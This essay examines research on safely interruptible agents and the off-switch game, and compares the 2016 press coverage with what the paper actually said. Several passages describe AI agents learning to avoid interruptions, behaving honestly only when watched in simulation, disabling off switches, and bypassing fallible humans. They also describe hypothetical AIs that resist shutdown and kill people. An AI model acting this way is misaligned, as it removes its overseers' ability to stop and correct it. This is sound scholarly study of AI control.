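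"Safely Interruptible Agents" works out how often an agent must ignore the interruption button to keep exploring. To try an unfamiliar action under constant interruption, the agent must ignore the button and also happen to explore. In one schedule, the chance of each shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to the state, so the chance of both shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, which guarantees that the agent tries every action infinitely often. If the chance of both shrank like 1/n², the sum would stay finite and the guarantee would fail.

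In the simplest version of this schedule, θ is 1 − 1/√n, so the robot ignores one press in ten after 100 visits to a state and one in a hundred after 10,000. Another schedule sets θ to 1 − 1/log t, where t is the total number of steps, and the robot still ignores about 7% of presses after a million steps. A designer can lower these rates by multiplying them by a small constant, but the robot then explores less where people interrupt it. El Mhamdi and colleagues pointed out that such slow schedules are meant for the worst case, in which an operator tries to interrupt at every step, and that θ could rise faster in practice.

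The parameter θ attracted the most technical questions under the announcement. One reader noticed that θ could apparently be zero at every step, which would make every policy interruptible, and asked why the paper allowed this. Someone from the authors' side replied, "We're working on the theta problem at the moment." They explained that the agent has to explore enough to converge on the best policy, which rules out θ = 1, but that people also need to be able to interrupt it in practice, so θ should tend to 1. The paper's definition of safe interruptibility requires θ to tend to 1, but its earlier definition of an interruptible policy does not.

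A commenter with the username V_V raised a deeper problem. If θ rises too quickly, the agent learns a biased picture of the world, and if it rises too slowly, the agent is unsafe. Either way, V_V wrote, "you can't trust the interruption switch as a failsafe mechanism". The objection is correct for a single press, but it is weaker if the operator can hold the button down, because the agent draws again at every step. With θ at 0.9, the chance that it ignores the button for three steps in a row is one in a thousand. How much that helps depends on how much damage the agent can do in one step.

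How fast θ may rise also depends on the algorithm. In *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies*, Armstrong studied a method that learns after each episode ends and gives extra weight to the kinds of episode that interruptions have made rare. The method finds the right values if θ in episode n is 1 − 1/log n, but it can fail if θ is 1 − 1/(n log n), even though every possible episode still occurs infinitely often. The rare uninterrupted episodes then get such large weights that a single one can outweigh everything the agent has learned before. In his example the true value is −2, but one version's estimate keeps jumping to about −1 and the other's to ever larger negative numbers.

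### Other limits

"Safely Interruptible Agents" assumes that the reward function is correct, so it does not address Russell and Wiener's worry that a machine might faithfully pursue the wrong purpose. An operator could still use the button to stop such a machine, and the paper mentions taking control of a misbehaving robot as one use. But between interruptions, the theorems guarantee only that the agent gets better at whatever its reward function specifies.

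The guarantees also hold only in the limit of endless learning. They don't establish when the bias will disappear or put a bound on what the agent does before then. *The Veto Variable* (2026) calls the guarantee "algorithm-specific and asymptotic".

Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether every algorithm could be repaired as easily as Sarsa. They left open the case of policy-search methods, which adjust a whole policy directly instead of keeping a table of values. Langlois and Everitt later showed why these are harder to repair. They built a small test environment in which cheating at a task scores one point more than doing it honestly. If the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in a simulation and stops it if it cheats there. In all 100 training runs, a policy-search method called an evolution strategy learned to behave honestly in the simulation and cheat in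 the real task. Q-learning cheated in both, and the supervisor stopped it every time. Q-learning scored lower, but Langlois and Everitt considered it arguably preferable because it made the flaw in the reward function obvious. Their result applies to ordinary policy search and doesn't rule out a repair.

Another problem arises when several agents learn together. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagined two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front and Bob behind. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down. He is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely, and Adam no longer dares to use controls that still work. Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm would not prevent this. The researchers had to write a new definition of safe interruptibility for groups of agents. When agents see only their own actions, the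 researchers could meet this definition only if the agents can detect interruptions and leave the affected experiences out of their learning.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" also left open how to handle interruptions that an agent knows about in advance, such as a shutdown at two o'clock every morning. People would want a robot to prepare for such an interruption, for example by first delivering what it is carrying, and the paper suggested that this might need a completely different solution.

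The paper reports no experiments, on a robot or in simulation. Richard Möhn tried an informal one, in which a program learns to balance a pole on a simulated cart and an interruption ends the attempt whenever the cart moves too far to the right, to position 1.0. With interruptions, the cart's average position shifted left by about 0.06 units with a version of Sarsa and 0.09 with Q-learning. Möhn had not used the paper's interruption policy or its schedule for θ, so he was not testing the theorem, though the result seems to conflict with the claim that Q-learning is the safe one. He wrote that he "ended up with more questions than answers". He had drawn firmer conclusions from an earlier version of the experiment, until Armstrong and another researcher pointed out flaws in the method.

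## What the June 2016 headlines said and where their words came from

MIRI announced the paper on Wednesday 1 June in *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), which gave the abstract in full and explained in a few paragraphs how interruptibility relates to corrigibility. The earliest dated news story, Business Insider's *Google has developed a 'big red button'* (2016), appeared that Friday. Its Indian edition is time-stamped 16:27, just before noon in London. The reporter knew the paper from MIRI's website and had not yet reached its authors. The story lists them as Orseau, Armstrong "and several others", but the paper had only those two authors.

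Over the weekend, technology sites mostly rewrote one another's stories. At 9to5Google, which covers Google's products, Li's *Google DeepMind has developed a ‘big red button’ to stop AIs* credited Business Insider and kept its verb, "developed". TechRadar's *Don't panic* took its story from Engadget, another technology site. On 4 June, Android Authority's *Google making it possible to securely stop AI robots from causing harm* (2016) opened by asking readers whether they were worried about the robot apocalypse. The next day, Slashdot's *Google Is Developing an AI Kill Switch* passed HotHardware's story on to a large audience of programmers.

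On Monday 6 June, the British men's magazine ShortList published *Google is developing a 'kill switch' for rogue robots* (2016), which began with a joke about keeping well away from the office printer. The same day, DFRobot, which sells robot parts, posted *Google is Working on a Kill Switch to Prevent an AI Uprising* (2016). The text seems to be Engadget's. Newsweek's story about saving the world also came out that week.

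The BBC interviewed Orseau on Wednesday 8 June, and other outlets then quoted him from the BBC. Until then, reporters had worked mainly from the paper and each other's stories. The exception was Business Insider, which heard back from both authors. Its updated text, which reappeared as the World Economic Forum's *What if robots decide they want to take control?* (2016), adds an email from Orseau and a remark by Armstrong that it is very hard to predict when people will need such a button.

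### Nine stories side by side

Five more stories belong to the same wave of coverage: Popular Science's *Google Considers Making A “Big Red Button” To Stop Dangerous A.I*, ITPro's *Google's big red button should stop AI becoming too powerful*, International Business Times' *Google working on emergency killswitch for rouge AI systems* (the site's spelling), eWeek's *Google, Oxford Researchers Study Way to Stop AI Systems From Misbehaving*, and Lange's short item in The Week, *This is how scientists are working to prevent a robot rebellion*. The table lists them with four of the stories above.

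| Outlet | Headline | What the researchers had made | Threat | Warehouse example | Limit reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business Insider | "Google has developed a 'big red button'…" | A button, and a framework for pulling the plug | AI "causing harm"; Bostrom's fear that machines may turn on people | No | Unclear whether every algorithm can have the property |
| Android Authority | "Google making it possible to securely stop AI robots from causing harm" | "A kill switch of sorts" | Harmful decisions; a robot apocalypse, half in jest | No | None |
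| HotHardware | "Google's DeepMind Is Developing An AI Kill Switch To Prevent A Skynet Apocalypse" | A "proverbial kill switch" | Super-intelligent AI gone rogue | No | None |
| TechRadar | "Don't panic: Google is building a 'kill switch' for dangerous AI" | A basic framework for a kill switch | "Super intelligent systems"; a robot army | No | Scheduled interruptions may be harder |
| Popular Science | "Google Considers Making A 'Big Red Button' To Stop Dangerous A.I.…" | A signal that tricks the machine into stopping | Rogue AI; the Singularity | No | Works only in "very specific scenarios" |
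| ITPro | "Google's big red button should stop AI becoming too powerful" | A button that fools the AI into shutting down | AI ruling the human race | No | Works for only some algorithms |
| International Business Times | "Google working on emergency killswitch for rouge AI systems" | A proposal for a kill switch | A machine that has learnt to ignore commands | Yes | None |
| eWeek | "Google, Oxford Researchers Study Way to Stop AI Systems From Misbehaving" | "What amounts to a kill switch" | AI "going rogue" like HAL 9000 | Yes | None |
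| Lange, The Week | "This is how scientists are working to prevent a robot rebellion" | A kill switch, still in development | A robot rebellion | No | "No system is ever going to be foolproof" |

Five of the nine stories report some limit of the solution, and two give the warehouse example as a concrete case of the problem, but no story does both.

The headlines are also a poor guide to the articles. eWeek has the calmest headline of the nine, but its article mentions HAL 9000 in the first sentence. Android Authority's article is calmer than its headline, and ends by saying that the real uses are probably "more functional", such as keeping a robot from walking into a lake or squeezing a cardboard box too tightly.

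Even outlets that used the right example could explain it wrongly. International Business Times quoted the warehouse passage at length, changing "this country", where it rains half the time, to "[the UK]", but wrongly introduced it as a lesson in teaching robots to make "contextual choices". Bayle's *Google works to prevent machine insubordination*, in the Philippine Inquirer, described a robot that carries boxes through the rain without realising it might damage them, until a person puts it on standby. It left out Orseau and Armstrong's concern, which was what the robot learns from the standby and whether it will still go outside when the sun is shining.

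### The better accounts

The Washington Post explained the bias well in a story that the Portland Press Herald reprinted. The writer begins with the Terminator and the Cylons of *Battlestar Galactica*, then tells readers that nobody is about to create a doomsday machine. The story gives the whole warehouse example correctly, including the unequal rewards and the 50 per cent chance of a shutdown, and adds only a comparison of rewards to dog treats.

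The Post described the solution less accurately. It compared the button to a "chloroform-soaked rag" and wrote that an ideal switch would stop the robot from remembering the event. But making a robot forget its interruptions amounts to deleting them from its training record. Orseau and Armstrong had warned against that fix in a footnote, and Q-learning keeps the interrupted trips in the record.

Motherboard, Vice's technology site, opened by saying that AI needn't be murderous or sentient to be dangerous, because any machine that can learn the wrong thing can do the wrong thing. It explained reward functions ("points or cookies"), the program that paused Tetris, the warehouse example and corrigibility. It also explained something most reporters left out, which is that an agent should not welcome interruptions either, or it may try to force people to interrupt it. The abstract includes this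 point in the phrase "prevent (or seek!)". Business Insider changed the phrase to "prevent, or seek to prevent", which removed the idea that an agent might seek interruptions.

Gizmodo Australia followed a silly claim about the paper with an accurate one. The writer quoted a line from the paper about robots whose misbehaviour could have irreversible consequences, and assumed that this "includes but is not limited to killing all humans". The writer then admitted that the paper "doesn't get nearly so apocalyptic" and keeps to simple examples such as robots in a factory.

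### Four claims set against the paper

#### Google was building a switch

The headlines differ on how far Google had got. In Popular Science it "considers making" a button, in TechRadar it "is building" a kill switch, and in Business Insider it "has developed" a button. Myers (2016) used the same verb as TechRadar in *Now scientists are building a ‘kill switch’ for Artificial Intelligence*. All four articles were describing the same paper, which reports no device and no plan to build one. Orseau and Armstrong assume the button exists and study what the agent learns after someone presses it.

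The mistake is smaller than it looks, though, because Orseau and Armstrong do specify part of what a stop button needs, namely a rule inside the agent for which signals count and what the agent does when one arrives. They mention a remote control and a digitally signed message, and add that the agent should not be interruptible "by anyone at any time". Popular Science picked this up and told readers that only the owners of an AI would be able to send the signal. The headline closest to the research was The Mary Sue's *Google and Oxford Are Working on an A.I. Kill Switch*, because it ended with the words "That A.I. Won't Learn to Turn Off", which describe the actual subject.

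#### The switch was for rogue or superintelligent machines

The claim about superintelligence has the most support in the paper. Orseau and Armstrong offered their last theorem as an answer to the worry about superintelligent agents, and its proof is the longest in the paper. MIRI's notice also had a paragraph on superintelligent systems.

But Newsweek's emphasis was badly off. The article began with Bostrom's warning that superintelligent machines might wipe out humanity, followed by his joke about why the Neanderthals hadn't "flicked the off switch" on humans and a recent hint by Musk that Google was the only company whose AI worried him. It then presented the big red button as Google's answer to these fears. Newsweek left out the warehouse, the learning bias and the algorithms, so its readers couldn't tell that most of the paper concerns programs that look up numbers in a table.

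ITPro went furthest, writing that the button was meant to stop any AI from becoming "intelligent enough to rule over the human race". The method doesn't limit intelligence. The paper's last theorem applies it to an agent too powerful for any computer to run, and the agent remains just as powerful.

The headlines used the word "rogue", but Orseau and Armstrong wrote "misbehaving". Both words can describe the same robot, but "rogue" suggests that it has turned against its owners, when the warehouse robot has only learned to stay indoors.

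#### It would always work

After a careful explanation, Motherboard concluded that a safely interruptible AI "can always be shut down, no matter what". The paper's definition is different, and an agent can meet either one without the other. Ordinary Sarsa can obey every press of the button and still fail the paper's definition, because it learns to avoid the places where people press it. A Q-learning agent can meet the paper's definition even if it ignores one press in ten while it explores.

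None of the nine stories in the table mentions that the robot must sometimes ignore the button while it is learning, and neither do Motherboard, Newsweek or the Washington Post. This is the most newsworthy limitation in the paper, so it is strange that so many reporters missed it if they were looking for alarming material.

Reporters most likely left out the reason for θ because it comes in the middle of the paper, among the definitions. On a deadline, they seem to have read only the introduction and the conclusion. The warehouse and Tetris examples are in the introduction. Business Insider, Li and ITPro reported the uncertainty about other algorithms, and TechRadar reported the question of scheduled interruptions. Both are in the conclusion, along with the much-quoted sentence about taking control of a misbehaving robot. The conclusion also mentions the question of whether the interruption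 probability could "grow faster to 1", but a reader who had skipped the middle would not understand it.

Popular Science added its own objection, that a sufficiently advanced AI "would probably be able to read this study and remove the interruption policy". Yudkowsky made much the same criticism in 2017, in the entry where he complained about uninformed media coverage.

#### People would always stay in charge

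The statement in The Week that DeepMind "plans to ensure that humans always remain in charge" was Lange's, not Orseau's. Two paragraphs later, she quoted him saying that no system would ever be foolproof and that this work was "one of the first steps".

The theorems are about what a machine learns from interruptions. Keeping people in charge also depends on someone noticing the trouble in time, understanding it, and daring to press the button, and the paper covers none of this. It also assumes that the designer wrote the right reward function, which people running a real machine can't take for granted.

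### Who supplied which words

The researchers themselves used the phrase "big red button" in the second sentence of their abstract. The next sentence gives "disabling the red button" as an example of what an agent might learn. Most reporters quoted the abstract, which is the most dramatic part of the paper. In the worked examples, the agents avoid interruptions by staying indoors or staying in state 1, and no robot touches a button.

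Orseau went further in his email to Business Insider than the paper's abstract. According to the abstract, an agent "may learn in the long run to avoid such interruptions". Orseau wrote that an agent that can predict a shutdown "will try to resist so as to get its reward". He used "will" where the abstract has "may", and he described an agent resisting a shutdown it predicts, not one learning a habit over many interruptions. His description fits the machine in Omohundro's argument, which knows what its switch is for, better than it fits the warehouse robot.

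He also described the machine as if it had feelings and beliefs. He told the BBC that a robot that misses its reward outdoors "will be frustrated", a line that the Portland Press Herald repeated. The algorithm just has a lower number in its table. In the same email he wrote that the framework could make the agent "believe" that it chooses to shut itself down. In the paper's more careful wording, it "looks as if" the agent decides, and the word "decides" is in quotation marks.

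Some outlets went further and described the method as trickery. Popular Science wrote that the machine "would need to be tricked" and compared the signal to the code words that control Bucky Barnes in the Captain America films. ITPro wrote that the method works by "fooling" the agent into believing that it will get an award for shutting down. ITPro added the award, probably by garbling Orseau's email, and so described a different method. Soares and colleagues had shown that rewarding an agent for shutting down can go wrong.

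The phrase "kill switch" came from the press. It does not appear in the paper, MIRI's notice or the Oxford announcements. Among these stories, its earliest dated use is in Android Authority on 4 June. Reporters often treated the phrase as someone else's, calling it "proverbial" or putting it in quotation marks, and International Business Times wrote that DeepMind and the Oxford institute had "proposed a 'kill switch'". A reader would naturally assume that the researchers had used the term.

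Reporters also supplied the words "uprising", "rebellion", "robocalypse", "Skynet" and "rogue", none of which appears in any researcher's text from June 2016. Arnold and Scheutz charge that the image of a big red button invited people to think of a last-gasp emergency measure. The charge is therefore fair about the sense of emergency, but the button does not explain the talk of war. Reporters took that from films and from what Musk, Hawking and Bostrom had been telling them for two years. Many of the stories name at least one of the three.

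### The Oxford releases

Oxford University's press office was much more restrained. Its release by Pickles, *How Oxford and Google DeepMind are making artificial intelligence safer*, is a few short paragraphs about agents that people can repeatedly and safely interrupt. It doesn't mention a kill switch, a button or superintelligence.

According to the paper's conclusion, people could use safe interruptibility to regain control of a misbehaving robot whose actions "may lead to irreversible consequences". Pickles quoted the sentence but replaced those words with an ellipsis. Business Insider, ITPro, Newsweek and Gizmodo all printed them, and Gizmodo's joke about killing all humans depends on them.

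The Future of Humanity Institute published a longer version with the same cut. Besides the Mars rover, it gives the example of an automated delivery vehicle that should not learn "to behave differently when watched". Armstrong's quotations are sober but broad. He compared an agent's tendency to keep its values with people's unwillingness to adopt "an alien system of values", and said that interruptibility, along with corrigibility in general, would let people change the agent's values without resistance. MIRI's earlier notice was stricter and left changes of goal to the older work on indifference.

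The restraint seems to have had little effect on the coverage. Business Insider worked from MIRI's website, and most of the others worked from Business Insider, Engadget, HotHardware or the BBC. Only eWeek's story echoes the release. Pickles wrote that the research "explores a method to ensure" that people can interrupt reinforcement learning agents. eWeek wrote "explores a method for ensuring", but changed the agents to "super-intelligent" systems of the future. If eWeek did use the release, its careful wording did not prevent this change.

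### What medicine knows about press releases

Coverage of health research offers a comparison for judging how unusual this was. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, along with the journal articles behind them and 668 news stories. The study checked whether the news exaggerated the article's claims and, if so, whether the press release had already done so. For example, if an article reported that people under stress drink more wine and a newspaper said that wine causes stress, Sumner's team would check whether the press release had made the same claim.

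They measured three kinds of exaggeration: advice to readers that was stronger or more direct than the article's, causal claims based only on correlations, and conclusions about people drawn from research on animals or cells. They rated causal claims on a seven-point scale, on which "might increase cancer risk" is weaker than "can increase", which is weaker than "increases". *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the work with releases from 2014 and 2015.

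| Kind of exaggeration | Releases with it, 2011 | News with it when the release had it / did not, 2011 | The same, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% / 17% | 49% / 60% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 81% / 18% | 82% / 16% |
| People from animals or cells | 36% | 86% / 10% | 72% / 9% |

Sumner and colleagues expressed the link as a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For causal claims, the odds of exaggerated news were about 4.3 (0.81/0.19) after an exaggerated release and about 0.22 (0.18/0.82) after a sound one, which gives a ratio of about 20. The ratio was 6.5 for advice and 56 for animal research. By these figures, roughly 70 to 85 per cent of the exaggerated stories followed an exaggerated release.

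Exaggeration did not clearly make a press release more likely to get news coverage. Among releases about correlations, 57% of the exaggerated ones and 50% of the others led to at least one news story, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bratton and colleagues found no clear advantage either, though they mention a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news.

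The replication is solid for causal claims and animal research but failed for advice, where sound releases led to slightly more exaggerated news than exaggerated ones did. Bratton and colleagues suspected that their definition of exaggerated advice was the reason. If a study links chocolate to good health and the press officer adds a warning not to eat too much, their method counts the warning as exaggeration.

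Both studies are correlational. Sumner and colleagues acknowledged that journalists might not have read the releases, and that something in the journal article might have led press officers and reporters to exaggerate in the same way. They thought this unlikely for health news, which depends heavily on releases. They also did not want to shift the blame from journalists to press officers. Scientists usually help to draft releases and approve them, so "most of the responsibility for exaggeration must lie with the scientific authors". *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that overstated causal claims fell from 28% of releases in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after the first study had attracted wide publicity, although other causes or chance could explain the drop.

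The June 2016 stories do not fit the main pattern. When the press release was sound, fewer than one in five health stories exaggerated, whereas most of the stories about safe interruptibility went well beyond both the paper and the releases. The comparison is rough, because nobody has drawn a random sample of the AI stories and there is no seven-point scale for grading claims about robot uprisings. Sumner and colleagues thought it unlikely that health reporters would bypass the release and pick up a tempting phrase from the paper, but that explanation fits this case well. Their method also uses the paper as its baseline, so a newspaper that repeated "big red button" would have been scored as accurate.

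### Lausanne, 2017

The familiar pattern did appear eighteen months later, when researchers at EPFL, the Swiss federal technical university in Lausanne, extended the work to groups of machines. Anne-Muriel Brouet (2017) wrote the university's release, dated 1 December and titled *How can humans keep the upper hand on artificial intelligence?* The phrase "upper hand" came from journalists. TechRadar ran "Humans keep the upper hand for now" under its headline in 2016, and TechCentral.ie had written that people would need another way "to gain the upper hand" over a machine that could override its off button.

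This time the strongest statements came from the scientists. Rachid Guerraoui, a co-author of the paper, said in the release that AI "will always seek to avoid human intervention" and create a situation in which nobody can stop it. Orseau and Armstrong had written "may" in their abstract, and Orseau had written "will" in his email, but Guerraoui said "will always". The 2016 paper had already proved that Q-learning does not learn to avoid interruptions. Guerraoui's colleague Alexandre Maurer said that the method would work however complicated the system was, and added, "We could use it with the Terminator and still have the same results."

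The release also wrongly describes the 2016 solution as weighting the robot's reward by the chance of rain, so that the robot has more reason to go outside. Orseau and Armstrong left the reward alone and changed how the agent learns. The release describes the new method more accurately. El Mahdi El Mhamdi explained that the method adds "forgetting" to the learning algorithms, like the memory-wiping flash in *Men in Black*. The Washington Post's chloroform metaphor would have fit this paper fairly well, because here the agents do leave some experiences out of their learning.

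El Mhamdi also described a limit that any reporter could have used. He said the approach works well when mistakes have minor consequences, but that for safety reasons the self-driving shuttle buses in the Swiss town of Sion could not use it without human supervision. He suggested training the system in a simulation of the town first.

EPFL later collected the resulting headlines in *LPD in the News*. Phys.org and Science Daily ran the release's title unchanged. The Geneva daily Le Temps asked whether AI was already out of control ("déjà hors de contrôle"), and SonntagsZeitung of Zurich wrote about taming it. Le Temps added the "already", but the loss of control came from the release, where Brouet had asked whether the learning process could spin out of control and answered "Possibly".

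EcoCloud, one of EPFL's own research centres, then produced the most alarming version. Its *Dynamic safe interruptibility* (2017) called the prospect of AI escaping human control "a frightening, but highly probable, scenario" and said that in 2014 this prospect had led Google to consider a "big red button" to "stop dangerous AI in an emergency". The year should be 2016, and the wording about the button is almost exactly that of the Popular Science headline. In the next sentence, EcoCloud's writer correctly explained that the difficulty lies in what the machine learns from frequent interruptions, not in stopping it.

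## The off-switch game and the stories about insecure robots

The agents in Orseau and Armstrong's theorems act as if nobody will ever interrupt them again. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models a robot that knows about its off switch and has to decide whether to disable it. Stuart Russell was one of the four authors, and the model expresses mathematically the remedy he had proposed in Scientific American, a robot that is unsure what people want. The introduction quotes a 1951 radio talk in which Alan Turing spoke of keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". The paper examines when a machine would have a reason to let people do that.

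### Three moves and their payoffs

The off-switch game has two players, a person and a robot, and lasts one round. The robot is considering an action that would be worth some amount U to the person. She knows whether she wants it but can't write down her preferences for the robot, which has only a list of possible values of U and their probabilities. The robot's goal is to do as well as possible for her. It moves first and can act at once (for example, by disabling the off switch), switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her decision.

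| Robot's move | If the person presses the switch | If the person lets it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |

Suppose the robot is about to throw away a pile of old newspapers. There is a 0.6 probability that the owner wants them gone, which makes throwing them away worth +3, and a 0.4 probability that she is saving them, which makes it worth −4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a rational owner stops it whenever she wants the newspapers, which avoids the loss and makes waiting worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 on average.

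The paper defines the robot's incentive to wait as

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max{E[U], 0}

where E is an average over the robot's beliefs and π(U) is the probability that the person lets it go ahead when the action is worth U. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the best the robot can do without asking. For the newspapers, Δ is 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6, which is exactly the average loss that the owner prevents (0.4 × 4).

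Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that Δ is never negative if the person is rational. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is nearly sure the action is good. If the chance that the owner wants her newspapers falls to 1%, acting is worth 2.93 and waiting 2.97, so the robot still waits. "The Off-Switch Game" compares this result to a theorem in decision theory that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

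The argument works only if the person's decision depends on U. If lightning cut the robot's power half the time, whatever the owner wanted, waiting would be worth 0.1 and the robot would do better to act at once.

### Fallible people and the toddler in the car

Real people press the wrong button. If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × 3 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 4 × e = 1.8 − 3.4e

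This is more than 0.2 only if e is below about 0.47, so the robot defers to someone who is wrong four times in ten but not to someone who decides by tossing a coin.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, showed that the robot's best move depends on just five numbers: the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and how reliable the person is in each case. The robot can therefore have a reason to bypass people who are merely too cautious. For example, a nervous owner might block every bad action but also nine in ten good ones. Waiting for her is then worth only 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18, so the robot would throw out the newspapers without asking.

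Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a less general model of human error, in which people rarely get important decisions wrong. The chance that the person lets the robot go ahead is 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), and a larger β means more mistakes. They also assumed that the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Under that assumption,

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C)

where π′(U) is how steeply the chance of approval rises with U, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and is larger when the person's decisions follow U closely. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the switch went off at random. Wängberg and colleagues objected that these assumptions about beliefs and errors are often unnatural, but the same trade-off appears in their version without them.

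A robot that is certain about its goal has no incentive to wait for its owner's decision. If it is sure that the action is worth +3, acting is worth 3 and waiting is worth 3 × (1 − e), where e is the chance that the owner switches it off. The robot can't learn anything from the owner's decision, and it would count any press of the switch as a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is the best choice for such a robot only if the owner is perfectly rational, and even then waiting is no better than acting at once.

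Their example of a person who should not have the switch was a toddler travelling alone to preschool in a self-driving car. They thought it irresponsible to give the toddler "a big red off switch", because the car has little uncertainty about its goal of driving safely to the school, and a toddler can't tell whether it is doing so. They added that the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because it depends on the toddler's limited reasoning.

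A designer can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. More uncertainty than that strengthens its incentive to wait for its owner's decision but reduces what it achieves for its owner, and the loss is steeper when it has many actions to choose from.

### Feature or bug

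*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether this kind of conditional obedience is desirable. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), which shares three authors with the off-switch paper, treats it as desirable. It shows that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that works out what someone wants and acts on it can always do better than one that follows their literal orders. It still argues that robots should "err on the side of obedience", partly because a robot's model of the person may be wrong.

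Carey (2017) argued in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that it is a bug. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework behind the off-switch game. In it, a robot learns a person's goals from her behaviour.) In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The person knows the risky option's true value and can advise the robot. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so that the robot calculates +54 where the true value is −50. The faulty robot takes the risky option whatever she tells it, because it always calculates a higher value for that option than for the safe one. One time in twenty the result is −50, which lowers the average result by 2.5 points. No strategy she uses can make up for this, because she can gain at most 2 in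 a round.

Adding an off switch that the robot may choose to obey changes nothing, because the robot is just as sure that shutting down would waste a good outcome. If the designers program it to obey the switch unconditionally, the person can get 0.9 points on average, unless the robot finds a way to avoid the switch. Carey argued that people need a shutdown button for when everything else has failed, including the programming of the robot's beliefs. Unless those beliefs are free of errors, the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

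A contributor to *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an online essay about the same framework, replied in the essay's comments that, as far as they knew, Hadfield-Menell and the other authors had never believed that their method solved Carey's case. The contributor added that every method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. This is fair, but the contributor is conceding that the off-switch game does not protect against bad code.

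The essay itself examines what happens when the game lasts more than one round. Suppose it lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. It proposes the bad one and the person tells it to shut down. The robot now knows that this action is bad, but it has 99 rounds left to find a better one, so it ignores the order. The essay offers a simple fix, a third button that means "wait", which the person can press when she wants a different proposal. The robot can then take an order to shut down to mean that she has no use for any of its actions. But if answering takes her time and effort, the best robot for her will not always ask, since an assistant that asked permission before picking up each mug would be safe but almost useless.

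### Learning without obeying

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out a further limit. In their game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide. In the newspaper example, suppose the robot could search the owner's diary and learn for certain whether she wanted to keep the pile. Disabling the switch and searching the diary is worth 1.8, while waiting for her is worth 1.8 − 3.4e, so the robot does better by disabling the switch if there is any chance she will make a mistake.

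Eliezer Yudkowsky based a general objection on this point, which he called the problem of fully updated deference. A robot defers because it has something to learn, so a clever one will learn all it can and then stop deferring. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrated the objection with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. When people try to shut it down, it asks their favourite colour, learns that it is red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

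The blog also published an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky. Russell replied that the AI in the example is completely certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers had given zero probability to every goal except coloured paperclips. He said a properly designed system would start with a wide range of possibilities, act cautiously and ask permission. He added that if the AI's final idea of what people want were wrong by 0.1%, they would still get at least 99.9% of the possible benefit. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops asking when it expects no more useful evidence, which may be long before it is certain, and that it can foresee that moment and protect itself in advance. He expected that any rule people now know how to write for learning human values would end up far from those values.

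The blog's author did not take a side, but thought the dispute depended on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that no evidence would correct. Carey's misplaced plus sign is one way this could happen, and it requires no strange assumptions about what people want. Russell's reply is strongest for a system whose designers have avoided such errors.

### Off-switching not guaranteed

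Neth (2025) tested the theorem's assumptions in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, using an example adapted from a later book by Russell. A digital assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so he is 90% sure she would like it. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 on average if her answer is always right.

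Now suppose that Rob gets the wrong answer with probability e, because he mishears Alice or because she isn't honest with herself. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41e, so Rob should book without asking if e is more than about 1.2%. In Russell's version the booking is worth between −40 and 60, and the same calculation gives a limit of about 31%. The limit falls as Rob becomes surer, and Neth showed that for any error rate above zero, Rob stops asking once he is sure enough.

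Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already found that a confident robot may bypass a fallible person, as the car does with the toddler. Neth's example is more troubling because Alice is a competent adult who is right almost 99% of the time.

Neth also questioned whether a machine would always choose to learn. The theorem assumes that the robot maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Exact updating takes too much computation in large problems, so a real machine would have to approximate it, and a machine that assigns some probability to updating wrongly can have good reason to refuse free information. Some decision rules that give extra weight to the worst outcome also lead an agent to avoid evidence, because evidence can mislead.

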